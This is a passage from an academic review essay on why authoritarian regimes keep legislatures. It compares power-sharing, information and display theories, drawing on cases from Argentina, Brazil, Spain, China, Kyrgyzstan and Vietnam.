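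Boix and Svolik's model largely leaves out the danger that an assembly could help allies organise an opportunistic rebellion. In the model, while the ruler keeps paying, no ally considers a challenger's offer because it isn't worth doing so as long as the other allies don't. That behaviour is consistent, but other patterns might also occur. Allies who meet regularly to check on the ruler can also discuss a replacement. An assembly that makes justified rebellions easier to organise could do the same for opportunistic ones, which might leave the ruler less secure than having no assembly.

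Meng and colleagues conclude that rulers share power only in fairly special circumstances. The allies must be able to hurt a ruler who refuses to share, but also willing to leave the ruler alone once they have their share. If the extra weapons or contacts they gain would tempt them to attack despite the extra spoils, the ruler is better off excluding them. The ruler must also be willing to share, and may not be even if sharing would guarantee survival. A ruler who wants to maximize lifetime wealth may prefer to keep everything for ten years and fight for the throne later, rather than live safely on a smaller income.

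Allies can also hurt a ruler without weapons. Medieval monarchs gave towns charters and seats in parliaments in return for taxes on trade, because merchants could hide their movable wealth from a king who tried to take it. This threat should be easier for a ruler to tolerate than an armed one, since a merchant who hides silver is less likely than a general to seize power. This difference may help explain why some rulers accepted parliaments that could refuse them money, although the argument doesn't apply to allies whose only leverage is their command of troops.

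### Argentina, Brazil and Spain

If a power-sharing deal depends on how strong the ruler's allies are, a legislature should have more influence where several groups in the regime are evenly matched than where one dominates. Alejandro Bonvecchi and Emilia Simison develop this idea in *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism* (2026), which compares military-backed dictatorships in Argentina, Brazil and Spain.

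In *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism*, Bonvecchi and Simison look at whether each faction in the ruling coalition is united and whether it is embedded in an organisation that gives its members their own resources and careers, as a navy does. Perez Quiroga (2026) explains the reasoning in a review of the book. When all the main factions are united and embedded, each can credibly threaten the others, and none can impose its will without risking a violent response. They therefore settle for a collective leadership and a "reviser" legislature, which has real power to amend and reject bills. When one faction is much stronger, it can ignore the rest, and the legislature becomes a "notary", which may amend bills but rarely rejects them. Where the balance keeps changing, the legislature alternates between the two types.

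Argentina is their example of a balanced regime. After the coup of 1976, the commanders of the army, navy and air force formed a junta above the president. They divided the ministries equally among the three services, and did the same with the seats on a new Legislative Advisory Commission. Bonvecchi and Simison (2017), in *Una dictadura sin centro*, used the Commission's newly declassified archive to study how it worked. The Commission had nine senior officers, three from each service, and decided by majority, so no service could pass a bill alone. Eight subcommittees of mid-ranking officers examined the important bills first. If the president disagreed with the Commission's verdict, the junta decided.

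*Legislaturas y disputa por las políticas públicas en dictadura y democracia* (Simison 2023) defends calling the Commission, a body of nine appointed officers, a legislature because it had formal lawmaking powers and the regime's rules allowed no law to pass without it. The president could not bypass it by issuing decrees with the force of law. The government's economic team apparently took the Commission seriously, since it hurried an initial package of measures through in the regime's first month, before the Commission existed.

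The service commanders could replace their members of the Commission at any time. But each service had internal factions, and removing a delegation could upset the balance between them, so the members had some independence even without legal protection. The Commission was a weak institution whose power came from the armed services behind it, which is close to what Meng and colleagues mean by coercive enforcement.

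In March 1979 General Jorge Rafael Videla's government proposed a new way of sharing tax revenue between the centre and the provinces. The provincial governors, themselves military appointees, objected in letters and meetings with the Commission. *Legislating with the autocrat?* (Bonvecchi and Simison 2026) reports that the Commission rejected a crucial part of the bill and that the final law differed greatly from what the government had wanted. According to Perez Quiroga, the air force used the Commission to bring about this reversal.

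The case fits the general idea that legislatures protect bargains among elites, but the mechanism differs somewhat from the one in Boix and Svolik's model. The governors knew what the bill would do and wanted to stop it, and the Commission let them do so. They were not trying to find out whether the president was hiding money. Its archive also records meetings at which members questioned officials, so the Commission may have helped with monitoring too, but its power to block was more important in this dispute.

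The executive was defeated on other bills besides the revenue bill. Simison reports that more than 23% of the executive's bills never became law, and that the Commission suggested changes to about 49%. The Commission explicitly rejected only 3%, so most of the bills that failed did so in some other way. The failure rate is still very high for a dictatorship. Bonvecchi and Simison (2017), in *Legislative Institutions and Performance in Authoritarian Regimes*, attribute the unusual number of defeats and amendments to the three-way division of power, the collective executive and the ability of several groups to introduce bills.

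The Commission was less useful to people outside the regime than to the Argentine officers who shared power through it, and it helped some outsiders more than others. It passed the government's law ending rent controls almost unchanged, including an article that barred the executive from intervening in rents again. The Commission's files contain no sign that any interest group took part. It spent far longer on a law about banks and other financial institutions. Business groups sent letters and reports about that law, and the Commission made substantial changes that went against the economic team's intentions.

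Brazil's generals, who ruled from 1964 to 1985, kept an elected Congress that included an opposition. Its influence varied with the rivalry between hardliners and moderates in the army, which Bonvecchi and Simison describe as unstable. When the officers in government were less united, deputies could frustrate tax policy and force changes to the constitution. The executive purged or closed Congress once unity returned, as it did after the Moreira Alves vote in 1968. Over the whole period, it carried out 22 purges and removed 186 deputies and nine senators, most of them from the opposition.

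Over the whole period, 8% of the Brazilian executive's bills failed to become law, about a third of the Argentine rate. Congress explicitly rejected 1.35% of them and suggested changes to 43%, close to Argentina's 49%. A bigger difference was Brazil's use of decree-laws. Its presidents issued about 118 of them for every 100 laws that began as executive bills in Congress. They could therefore bypass uncooperative deputies, so the failure rate for bills probably overstates how much Congress could constrain them.

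On rents, Brazil's Congress did more than Argentina's Commission. Brazil's military government also wanted a law that would prevent future intervention, but Congress removed the article that would have done so, largely because of pressure from opposition deputies and interest groups. Voters wrote to their deputies, and newspapers covered the debates. Brazil's elected deputies were thus more open to public influence, though Argentina's officers had a better forum for restraining each other.

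Spain under Francisco Franco is the unbalanced case. His coalition included soldiers, Catholics, monarchists and members of the Falange, the Spanish fascist party, but only the faction he led was consistently united and embedded. In November 1957 his government sent the Cortes, Spain's parliament, a bill on the central government's tax and spending rules. Members of the Cortes proposed 44 amendments, but Franco rejected most of them and the law passed essentially as drafted. He never needed to dissolve or purge the Cortes, and he could often bypass it by issuing decrees.

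Three regimes are too few to settle how much the factions mattered compared with the rules, even with the striking contrast between Videla and Franco. Argentina's president could not legislate by decree, while Franco and the Brazilian presidents could, and that alone could account for a good part of the difference. Bonvecchi and Simison can reply that Argentina's officers denied the president this power because of the balance among the armed services. In that case, the factions had their effect through the rules. This is plausible for Argentina, where the officers designed the regime to keep any one person from dominating it, but Brazil's officers had the same aim and still let their president legislate by decree.

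Perez Quiroga raises a related concern about applying the theory elsewhere. Bonvecchi and Simison identified the factions by comparing established national histories, which works when historians broadly agree. In a more secretive or less studied regime, researchers might instead judge a faction's strength by what it won in the legislature. The theory would then be almost impossible to disprove, because any legislature that defeated the government would count as proof that the factions were balanced.

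A well-balanced bargain doesn't necessarily last, either. Argentina's dictatorship had the strongest power-sharing chamber of the three and survived for seven years, while Franco ruled until he died. The two countries differed in many other ways, including Argentina's defeat in the 1982 Falklands War, so this comparison can't show that sharing power shortened the regime's life.

Franco's Cortes is a more direct puzzle for the commitment theory. The Cortes could not make his promises credible to rival factions if he could reject its members' amendments at will, yet he let them keep proposing amendments. Bonvecchi and Simison's chapter *Spain* (2026) offers an explanation that has little to do with commitment, which is that Franco learned from the amendments how much dissent there was over each proposal and could then decide which reforms to pursue and which to withdraw before opposition hardened.

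## The view that legislatures bring the ruler information

According to the information theory, rulers keep legislatures partly because deputies will report some of what other people conceal. Most dictators have trouble learning about problems, because citizens hide their complaints for fear of punishment and officials hide their failures for fear of dismissal. Franco, for example, had a reason to read amendments he intended to reject, since people who depended on him might not have told him in person what was wrong with a bill.

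### Why rulers are badly informed

In late 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist leader, condemned unrest in the city of Timişoara from a balcony in Bucharest. Tens of thousands had cheered him in the same square in 1968, but this time the crowd, which Party officials had hastily assembled, jeered. He was visibly shocked, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses this scene to introduce a problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe described in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less they say what they really think, so a powerful ruler may have more reason to feel insecure.

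In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, nobody knows for certain whether the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always gets public support, but an unpopular one sometimes gets it too, and more often in a more repressive regime. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 40% chance that the ruler is popular, and then a crowd cheers. If an unpopular ruler would get cheers only one time in ten, the chance rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 87%. If fear is so great that an unpopular ruler would get cheers nine times in ten, the ruler learns almost nothing, because the chance rises only to about 43%.

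The ruler must then decide whether to call out the security forces. This is expensive, and wasteful if the cheers are sincere, but an unpopular ruler who does nothing may lose power. Gehlbach and colleagues find that the most repressive rulers mobilise as a precaution, which costs them little because their forces are already on the payroll. Moderately repressive rulers may gamble that the cheers are sincere, as Ceauşescu did. In a mild dictatorship the cheers are believable, so the ruler can safely do without mobilising.

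In this model, the ruler and the opposition see the same crowd. If the crowd jeers, the ruler knows to mobilise, but opponents also know that an undefended ruler would fall. Public bad news therefore both helps and endangers a ruler, which is the main difficulty with using a legislature to collect it.

A ruler would like to hear complaints without helping the people who make them find each other. Suppose a chemical plant is poisoning wells in one county. The villagers complain to the county government, which approved the plant and would rather not tell the capital. If a deputy from the county mentions the wells in a committee, a ministry may close the plant before anyone protests. But if the deputy says the same thing on television, people who live near other plants may realise that they have the same problem and a possible ally.

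### Representation within bounds in China's congress

In *Making Autocracy Work*, Truex (2016) argues that China's Communist Party encourages deputies to the National People's Congress to pass on their constituents' needs, but only on subjects it doesn't consider sensitive. A deputy can ask for a rural clinic or a cleaner river, for example, but not for competitive elections. Truex calls this "representation within bounds".

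The Party needs deputies who work hard on matters like clinics but stay silent about elections, and voters can't give them a reason to do either. Truex thinks the Party provides the incentives itself. It trains deputies in what it expects and rewards or punishes them according to how they behave. Deputies who cause trouble also risk losing the spoils of a seat, which Truex had tried to measure in a 2014 article on deputies' firms.

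In Truex's formal model, how much representation a ruler wants depends on how likely a revolution would be to succeed. If a revolution would almost certainly fail, citizens can't credibly threaten the regime, and the ruler does best by ignoring them. *The Evolution of the NPC* (Truex 2016) uses this reasoning to interpret the congress's history. The reasoning implies that a ruler who felt completely safe would have little use for deputies' reports, however accurate they were.

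Truex (2016), in *Introduction*, contrasts the common criticism that deputies are "tone-deaf" with examples of deputies who work hard. *Testing Representation* (Truex 2016) describes one of the most energetic, Zhou Hongyu. He set up a website where constituents could read his proposals and send him their own, and he submitted 212 opinions and motions between 2003 and 2012. In 2003 he proposed free compulsory schooling in rural areas, but the Ministry of Finance rejected the idea as unaffordable. Zhou worked out the cost with other experts, proposed the idea again in 2004, and reportedly slipped a copy of the proposal into Premier Wen Jiabao's hands. A 2006 law guaranteed rural children nine years of free schooling, and the Party later gave Zhou a third term.

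This case fits the theory as well as any could, although the government may have been moving towards free schooling anyway. Zhou is also an unusual deputy, and the state media have celebrated him as one, so his career is weak evidence about the other 3,000 or so.

*Conclusion* (2016), the last chapter of the book, summarises Truex's broader evidence from the congress that sat from 2008 to 2012. Truex compared the proposals and comments that deputies had made public with estimates of what people in their provinces wanted and how strongly they felt about it, based on the 2008 China Survey and demographic data. The two tended to match at the provincial level. Deputies also appeared to respond to sudden changes in public opinion, except on issues where preferences were strong.

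Truex examined a random sample of deputies' opinions from the provincial congress of Hainan, an island in the south, to see whether such proposals had any effect. About half appeared to have had a tangible influence on policy. None of the proposals in the Hainan data called for political reform, which is what the theory predicts. The figure for influence may be too high, because deputies who have learned what officials will accept can propose things that officials already intend to do.

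Truex also compared deputies whom the Party kept for the next congress with deputies of similar personal and professional backgrounds whom it dropped. Those it kept had about 20–50% more publicly available proposals. Each additional proposal seemed to raise a deputy's chance of another term by about 2%.

The reselection result is probably the best evidence for the theory, because a regime that only wanted deputies to approve its decisions would have no reason to prefer those who speak up. But Truex could only count proposals that were made public. If the authorities or the media publicized the work of deputies who were already in favour more than that of others, those deputies would seem to have made more proposals even if they hadn't. The Party may also value hard work in general, without caring much what the proposals contain.

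These results describe the congress before Xi Jinping became Party leader. They may not hold for the years since, when the Party has demanded closer obedience from the legislature.

### What local deputies do for their constituents

China also has people's congresses in its townships, counties, cities and provinces. Voters elect only the township and county ones directly, choosing from candidates whom Party-led committees have vetted. Deputies at these two levels should be the most likely to know what ordinary people are unhappy about.

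*Authoritarian Parochialism* (Manion 2013) reports on surveys of 5,130 deputies in 49 township, county and municipal congresses in Zhejiang, Hunan and Anhui provinces. Manion and Chinese colleagues carried out the surveys between 2007 and 2009. Half the deputies said their most important responsibility was to do practical things for the public and solve concrete problems, while only 1.5% chose explaining and promoting official policy. When Manion asked which view of the job was closest to their own, 60% said deputies should side with the majority of their constituents, and 23% said deputies should obey the Party because it knows people's interests best.

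Deputies might say this to flatter themselves, so their actions matter more. The table gives yearly averages for deputies who sat in only one congress.

| Congress | People per deputy | Reported problems acted on | Requests for help met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Township | 726 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| County | 2,742 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Municipal | 11,203 | 22.3 | 2.9 |

For every 1,000 constituents, a township deputy acted on about five times as many problems as a municipal deputy. Part of the reason may be that voters don't elect municipal deputies directly, but the number of constituents must matter too. A deputy to the National People's Congress represents nearly half a million people on average, and so is very badly placed to hear about any one constituent's problems.

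The figures rely on deputies' own reports, and only 53% of those approached replied. Those who did may have been the more active ones. As a check, Manion asked constituents in some of the townships how often they contacted deputies, and their answers roughly matched the deputies'. *Information for Autocrats* reports that the full constituent survey had 983 respondents.

Most of the problems that constituents reported were local and practical. Infrastructure, especially roads, made up 26% of the problems township deputies mentioned and 19% of those county deputies mentioned. Others concerned farming, housing and pollution. One county deputy told Manion about a road-widening plan that would have raised fees in the deputy's township. When the highway and transport departments both insisted on it, the deputies took their case to the deputy head of the county government, who dropped the plan.

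The congress never voted on this road. Local congresses meet for a few days a year at most and can't allocate money to particular places, so deputies have to plead with the government between sessions. In the surveys, 87% of deputies thought the government was attentive to congresses, and some told Manion that officials had to listen because a congress could legally remove them. Manion thinks these deputies probably overestimate their influence, since the Party controls officials' careers.

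Manion argues that officials listen because they fear unrest. The Party scores local leaders against targets when it decides on bonuses and promotions. Many petitions lower a leader's score, and serious unrest cancels out achievements in everything else. A deputy who reports that a village is angry about a road therefore gives local leaders a chance to fix the problem before their superiors notice.

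This differs from the original theory because Manion's deputies inform the local government, and Beijing may never hear about the road. The leadership still benefits if the road gets fixed and nobody protests. But the same targets give local leaders a reason to hide any problem they can't or won't fix, especially their own misconduct. Problems with local officials made up only 3.5% of the reports that township deputies mentioned and 4.8% of those that county deputies mentioned. It seems more likely that people took such complaints elsewhere or kept quiet than that they had few.

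China's local congresses have some tools for uncovering officials' failures. *Local People's Congresses and Governing China* (O'Brien 2009), a review of two books, describes tours on which deputies check whether officials are enforcing laws, and appraisals in which local leaders must explain their work. Appraisal results can affect promotions. But a 1994 study of Anhui found that officials had dealt with only about 30% of the problems that inspections identified. Some deputies who tried to remove corrupt leaders or inspected too thoroughly were detained or assaulted. Members of the committees that run the congresses often live in the same compound as the officials they supervise.

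Kevin O'Brien had found a more mixed picture of deputies in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Some acted both as regime agents, who explained official policy to the public, and as "remonstrators", who petitioned officials on the public's behalf. Others did very little. Manion reads O'Brien's 39 interviews as showing that the deputies saw themselves mainly as agents, and suggests that the interviews came too early to capture the effect of a 1992 law requiring deputies to keep close links with constituents. Method could also explain part of the difference, since a questionnaire on which deputies name only their most important duty will not record their other duties.

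### Dissent in Kyrgyzstan's parliament

Several parties held seats in Kyrgyzstan's parliament, the Jogorku Kenesh, in the late 2010s, so criticism there was harder to keep within limits than in China. The political scientist Sarah Hummel's *Mutual Restraint in Nondemocratic Legislatures* (2026) examines deputies' votes and the fate of bills between 2016 and 2020. According to the summary in Poliscidata's *Mutual Restraint*, deputies often kept their dissent within tolerated limits, and the regime mostly left low-stakes criticism unpunished. Hummel describes this as a reciprocal bargain. Deputies would stop complaining if the regime punished every complaint, and the ruler would lose a source of information. The regime, in turn, would have less reason to tolerate criticism on small matters if deputies also attacked it on important ones.

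Open opposition was rare. CABAR, a Central Asian news and analysis site, looked at all the votes between September and December in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found that only 2% went against the bill. On its own, this figure could mean that deputies were afraid, that someone had paid them, or that they liked the bills.

*Representation in the Kyrgyz Jogorku Kenesh* (Hummel 2019), an earlier paper on roll-call votes from 2016 to 2018, has a better way to distinguish between explanations. If deputies were representing voters as they would in a democracy, they would have opposed any bill that harmed their constituents, especially as an election approached, and relented only if the text changed substantially. If they were informing the leadership without challenging it, they would have saved their dissent for less strategic subjects and for bills from the opposition. They would also have relented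 by a bill's later stages, even if it had not been amended, because they had already made their objections known.

Hummel found that deputies generally behaved in the second way, though some parties acted more democratically than others. The dissent that faded without amendments fits the information theory, but co-optation could have produced the same voting record, since a deputy might have stopped objecting because a minister had offered a contract or a job between readings.

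The regime's side of the bargain is harder to observe. If deputies avoid every dangerous subject, the regime has few occasions to punish anyone, and it is hard to tell a tolerant ruler from one whom deputies fear. Later events help a little. Protests over a parliamentary election brought down President Sooronbay Jeenbekov in October 2020. Under the new leadership, deputies in the parliament that sat until 2025 emphasised their loyalty to the president and the security chief, and those who dared to disagree "quickly fell from grace", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The contrast suggests that the earlier tolerance was real but lasted only as long as the people in power wanted it to.

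Jeenbekov's fall also suggests that there are limits to what a ruler can learn from restrained criticism. Deputies who dissented only on unimportant bills could hardly have told him how angry people would be about the election.

### What a chamber adds to petitions and polls

A ruler can find out about grievances without a legislature. China has petition offices, opinion polls, officials who monitor the internet, and many protests. The official count of "collective public security incidents", which Manion cites, grew tenfold between the early 1990s and 2005, to roughly 87,000. Scholars put the 2010 figure at 180,000 or more. There might have been more protests without the local congresses, but deputies clearly didn't catch most grievances in time.

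Among the ruler's other sources of information, polls pose the greatest difficulty for the theory. Truex could test whether deputies reflected public opinion only because a survey had already measured it. If that survey was accurate, the leadership could have read it instead of asking deputies. If people had hidden their views from the interviewers, the survey was a poor standard for judging deputies. Defenders of the theory must therefore argue that deputies supply something other than a measure of opinion.

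Deputies can supply workable proposals. Zhou came back with an estimate of what abolishing rural school fees would cost, whereas a poll might have found only that parents disliked them. Deputies can also find out how widespread a problem is. A county deputy told Manion that deputies from one township look for others with the same complaint before submitting a proposal, so that the government knows the problem is general. A petition office could in principle do this sorting too, but its staff may be less able to tell which letters matter.

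Deputies also have permission to complain. Chinese law requires them to report their constituents' problems, so raising one is part of the job and less likely to look disloyal. A villager who petitions has no such protection, and local officials lose points for each petition, which gives them a reason to stop the villager from sending it. This advantage is smaller for deputies who are officials themselves, who make up more than a third of the national congress.

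The Party can learn from elections to a chamber whom people trust. Voters and Party committees can both nominate candidates for the township and county congresses. Manion found that voters' nominees tended to be long-standing residents of the district, while the Party's were chosen more for competence and presumed loyalty. The vetting committees let a substantial number of the voters' nominees onto the ballot, though they could have blocked them. Manion's explanation is that if too few voters turn out or no candidate wins a majority, the election fails and the authorities have to hold another. Only 1–2% of these elections failed in 2001 and 2006, which may mean that the committees had paid attention to the nominations.

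None of this would have helped Ceauşescu much. He didn't know people wanted him gone, and deputies who work within bounds don't raise that subject. The absence of calls for political reform in Hainan doesn't show the Party how many people there want it. Deputies seem useful for finding out about roads, schools and pollution, which can cause unrest, but a ruler who wants to know how secure the regime is would have to look elsewhere. A more public chamber might reveal more but also do more to rally opponents, which is one reason researchers have paid so much attention to Vietnam's televised query sessions.

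The theory also explains local congresses better than national ones. A township deputy knows a few hundred people and can walk to the government office. The central government could collect proposals from the provinces by appointing several thousand correspondents and reading their letters. It wouldn't need to bring them to Beijing every March to approve a budget by a huge majority. The leadership arranges that result in advance and learns very little from it.

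## The view that legislatures display the ruling party's strength

An arranged vote makes more sense if its audience is outside the leadership. In March 2025 China's full congress approved the government's annual work report by 2,882 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. Xi Jinping can't have learned much from the result, but an official who was privately dissatisfied with him could see that almost nobody in the hall was prepared to dissent.

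Paul Schuler makes the fullest case for the display theory in *United Front* (2021), a study of Vietnam's National Assembly. He argues that legislatures in states with only one legal party exist primarily to signal the party's dominance and legitimacy. In his view, displays of unity such as overwhelming election victories, near-universal turnout and almost unanimous votes, even on controversial laws, influence people in much the same way as propaganda.

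Near-unanimous votes are evidence of the party's strength even though everybody knows that the party arranges them, because a party that was losing control of its own members would find them harder to arrange. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that the party has firm control. Suppose also that a party with firm control gets a near-unanimous vote 95% of the time, and a party without it gets one 40% of the time. After a near-unanimous vote, the official should raise the estimate to about 70%. After a visibly split vote, the official should lower it to about 8%.

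In this example unanimity is only mildly impressive, but losing it would be alarming, so a party that has accustomed people to unanimous votes will find it hard to give them up. Tuong Vu's review of *United Front* describes Schuler's version of this problem, the "signalling trap", in which a party has to keep showing its strength and resist opening up.

Like the allies in Boix and Svolik's model, the official also has to guess how many colleagues would join a rebellion. An official who has just watched thousands of them vote as instructed has reason to expect that few would.

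### Votes in China's congress

China's congress is the clearest example of a legislature that displays the ruling party's strength, because its deputies do little else in public. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions. NPC Observer published the 2025 figures, and Changhao Wei (2026), who runs the site, published those for 2026.

| Resolution | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
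| Government work report | 2,882–1–1 | 2,759–1–2 |
| Standing Committee report | 2,875–5–4 | 2,757–2–3 |
| Development plan | 2,866–8–10 | 2,748–3–11 |
| Central and local budgets | 2,857–17–10 | 2,745–11–6 |
| Supreme People's Court report | 2,841–31–12 | 2,703–44–15 |

At the 2026 session, deputies also passed a law on ethnic unity that wrote Xi's policy towards minorities into statute, with three voting against and three abstaining. The court's report drew the most dissent in both years, but only about 2% of deputies withheld their support from it in 2026.

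Deputies used to dissent in much larger numbers. In April 1992, 1,767 of the 2,633 deputies present voted for the Three Gorges dam, while 177 opposed it and 664 abstained. In March 2013, 605 voted against the Supreme People's Court's report and another 120 abstained. Both resolutions passed, and neither vote did the regime any obvious harm.

These votes are awkward for a theory in which unanimity is so important. A defender could point out that the 2013 session also elected Xi president, with one vote against and three abstentions. On this view, deputies who were unhappy with the courts could protest without appearing to oppose the leader. That seems reasonable, but it means a party can tolerate quite a lot of public disagreement as long as the disagreement doesn't appear to be with the leader.

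### Elections and public opinion in Vietnam

Vietnam's elections look less like a display because they have more candidates than seats, but candidates must pass a vetting process known as the "five gates". In APARC's January 2021 interview *A Balance of Power*, Schuler explains that candidates can't contact voters independently or draw contrasts with their rivals. They may campaign only at a handful of events that the Party controls, in the few weeks after the lists become final.

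To find out why people vote anyway, Schuler combined election returns with survey data from the same districts. He found little evidence that competitive races raised turnout, that people voted strategically or that they knew much about the candidates. People with Party connections were more likely to take part. Hai Hong Nguyen (2022), in another review of the book, notes that many people ask relatives to vote on their behalf. The Vietnamese's *More Than a Rubber Stamp* calls participation compulsory, but "mobilised by the Party" seems to describe Schuler's findings better.

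This counts against the view that the Party learns what people want from their votes. It fits the display theory better, since collecting ballots from nearly every household requires an organisation that reaches nearly every household.

Schuler also tested whether the display affects public opinion. It could do so by convincing people that resistance is futile or that the regime deserves support. In an online survey experiment, information about the Assembly's activities made Vietnamese citizens more likely to see it as a meaningful body whose members had won their seats competitively. This improved their view of the Party and the political environment.

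So the evidence favours persuasion over intimidation. Unanimous votes may still make resistance look hopeless, especially to wavering officials, but a survey of internet users is a poor test of this because none of them had to decide whether to join a revolt.

Legislatures don't seem to be a great source of legitimacy everywhere, either. Williamson and Magaloni (2020), in *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared trust in the legislature and the executive in 23 countries with authoritarian or partly authoritarian governments. People trusted the legislature less in every country except Singapore, where trust in the two was equal. The gap was 23 percentage points in Cameroon and more than 25 in Jordan. Williamson and Magaloni suggest that an unpopular chamber can still be useful because a ruler can blame it for failures. That reason is very different from the one in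 Schuler's experiment.

### Why a party would televise criticism of its ministers

In November 2010 Nguyen Minh Thuyet, a little-known deputy in Vietnam's Assembly, proposed a vote of confidence in the prime minister in a speech broadcast live on television. He said there was evidence of a cover-up of massive losses of state money. Vinashin, a state-owned shipbuilder, had run up debts of more than $4 billion. The proposal failed, but the Party never punished Thuyet. By contrast, the authorities in Syria and Eritrea had jailed or killed deputies who challenged those in power.

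Schuler thinks that a chamber can't both display unity and encourage frank criticism. Where an opposition party holds seats, its attacks on the government show only that the opposition disagrees. In a one-party chamber, the ruling party has vetted every deputy, so an attack on the party looks like a split inside it. Deputies could speak frankly behind closed doors, but then the chamber would give the leadership little that it couldn't get from internal polls or state journalists.

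The Soviet Union's experience suggests that the danger is real. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev allowed competitive elections to a new Congress of People's Deputies and put its sessions on television. The sessions gripped the country and challenged his control of the reforms. Schuler also cites a suggestion that the docile debates of the old Supreme Soviet had misled Gorbachev, whom they were supposed to benefit, into thinking the public supported him.

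Some rulers of one-party states have complained that their legislatures were too quiet, including Julius Nyerere in Tanzania in the 1960s and Do Muoi, who led Vietnam's Communist Party in the 1990s. Schuler doesn't take these complaints as evidence that the rulers wanted independent deputies, because they could have changed the electoral and legislative rules to get them and chose not to.

He explains Thuyet's speech by arguing that Vietnam's Party leadership delegates a lot of authority to the government. When something goes wrong in a field the government manages, deputies can attack the ministers responsible and direct public anger away from the Party. Deputies keep quiet on matters the leadership handles itself. China's leaders also tried to separate the Party from economic management in the 1980s, but the effort stopped after the Tiananmen crisis of 1989. China's leaders now have less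 use for televised attacks on ministers because the public would find it harder to blame the government alone.

The history of the Assembly's reforms supports this account. Schuler finds that Party leaders backed giving the Assembly more staff, televised query sessions and regular confidence votes, though one might have expected economic liberalisers to be behind these changes. He also finds that opponents of economic reform initially wanted a way to challenge its supporters in the government. They may have wanted to learn about policy failures too, but their choice of television suggests that they wanted others to hear about those failures as well.

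The Party and the government overlap, however. The prime minister whom Thuyet attacked was one of the Party's most senior leaders and sat on its Politburo. Schuler concedes that citizens may not distinguish the two institutions in the abstract, but thinks they can still blame the person who heads the government without losing confidence in the Party leadership.

### Which ministers face questions

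If Schuler is right, public interest in a subject should lead to debate only when the Party has delegated that subject to the state. *Position Taking or Position Ducking?* (Schuler 2020) tests this with an automated analysis of what deputies say, measuring public interest by Google searches. Deputies took positions on subjects that people cared about only when the Party had delegated them. Public attention likewise made hearings more likely only when the leadership did not control the subject directly.

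In an earlier test for his doctorate, Schuler (2014), in *Deliberative Autocracy*, measured the Party's control of each ministry. He looked at debates on the 115 laws that the ministries would implement. For each ministry, he calculated how often deputies mentioned the Communist Party, how often they mentioned the Politburo and how many of the debates had no public transcript. He put each figure on a ten-point scale and averaged the three. The defence ministry scored as the most tightly controlled, while transport, industry and finance were among the least.

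Ministers answered questions in 46 query hearings between 2007 and 2013. Some ministries faced as many as six, but defence and foreign affairs faced none. Across 19 ministries, each extra point of Party control was associated with about half a hearing fewer over the period.

That result is less solid than it looks. When Schuler accounted for how often people searched for each ministry, the estimate shrank to about a third of a hearing and was no longer statistically significant. When he also removed two unusual ministries, it shrank to a quarter but became significant, because the remaining ministries fitted a line much better. One of the two was the construction ministry, which never faced a hearing even though the Party controlled it loosely and the public searched for it a lot. Schuler speculates that it was spared because construction generates spoils for too many people in the Party.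 He may be right, but removing one of the clearest counterexamples from a sample of 19 is hard to justify.

Controlling for searches could also hide some of the effect, because people look up ministers they have just seen on television. Some of the index's scores are odd. For example, education appears to be under tighter control than the police, partly because one of only three education debates had no transcript. The later article has the advantage of examining what deputies said as well as which ministers they questioned.

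Vinashin became a national scandal in mid-2010. When the Assembly met that autumn, its chairman, Nguyen Phu Trong, who soon afterwards became the Party's general secretary, announced that it would examine the affair and told deputies to concentrate on the transport minister's responsibility for state companies. Public interest in the South China Sea also surged several times, after clashes with Chinese ships and a Chinese plan to sell drilling rights in waters that Vietnam claims. But the foreign and defence ministers never had to answer questions about it, and the chairmen didn't mention it when they opened the sessions.

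### Where the display and information theories disagree

Both theories treat the legislature as a tool of the ruler, and neither predicts that deputies will defeat the leadership. Under the information theory, deputies are doing their job when they reveal unwelcome facts, whereas under the display theory they are causing a problem, unless the facts embarrass someone the leadership is willing to see embarrassed.

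Schuler's main result doesn't clearly distinguish between the competing explanations. Truex also expects deputies to stay silent on sensitive subjects, and foreign policy may be one of them. A leadership has more to learn about ministries it doesn't run. Williamson and Magaloni accept Schuler's account of blame, but they also think the hearings help the regime monitor officials it has trouble watching.

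The Vinashin affair offers some evidence for each side. By the time Thuyet spoke, state media had been reporting on the company's debts for months, so the leadership can't have learned much about them from his speech. But deputies had raised the heavy debts of several state companies in a 2009 hearing, before the scandal broke, and that warning looks more like useful information.

Schuler's view would be much less plausible if deputies repeatedly criticised, on live television and without punishment, something the Party leadership runs itself, such as policy towards China. A single outburst would not be enough, since vetting sometimes fails. Researchers would also have to establish who controlled the subject before they looked at the debate, or they could explain away any criticism by deciding afterwards that some leader must have wanted it.

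This temptation is strong because leaders sometimes seem to use deputies as proxies. In November 2012 another deputy, Duong Trung Quoc, urged the prime minister to resign, a month after an attempt in the Politburo to remove him had failed. Schuler found no proof that the prime minister's rivals were behind Quoc's speech. In 2014 Schuler thought that the Party had wanted criticism over corruption but had neither expected nor intended Thuyet's call for a confidence vote, but in *United Front* he treats such attacks as part of how Party leaders restrain the government. Thuyet's speech can support either reading, so it is weak evidence for the theory.

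Votes are another way to test this view. In June 2010 the Assembly rejected the government's plan for a high-speed railway between Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. A single defeat could be a way of blaming the government, but if such defeats became common, it would be hard to argue that the chamber mainly serves to display unanimity.

In the 2021 interview, Schuler also predicted that the Assembly would become less visible if the Party took more direct control of the government. Nguyen's review reports that the Assembly initially became more assertive after that year's elections. The Diplomat (2025) argues that it has since gone back to passing general framework laws, which leave more to government decrees. But 97 deputies still spoke at a query session in June 2025, mostly on economic matters and people's livelihoods, according to VietnamPlus. Those subjects fit Schuler's theory, though the Assembly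 hasn't obviously disappeared from view.

Wu (2024), in *The Dynamics of Factional Politics*, argues that worsening factional struggles strengthened the Assembly and gave it considerable autonomy. If so, leaders who encouraged deputies to attack their rivals may have found it increasingly hard to control what else the deputies did.

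## Whom deputies answer to in Vietnam's National Assembly

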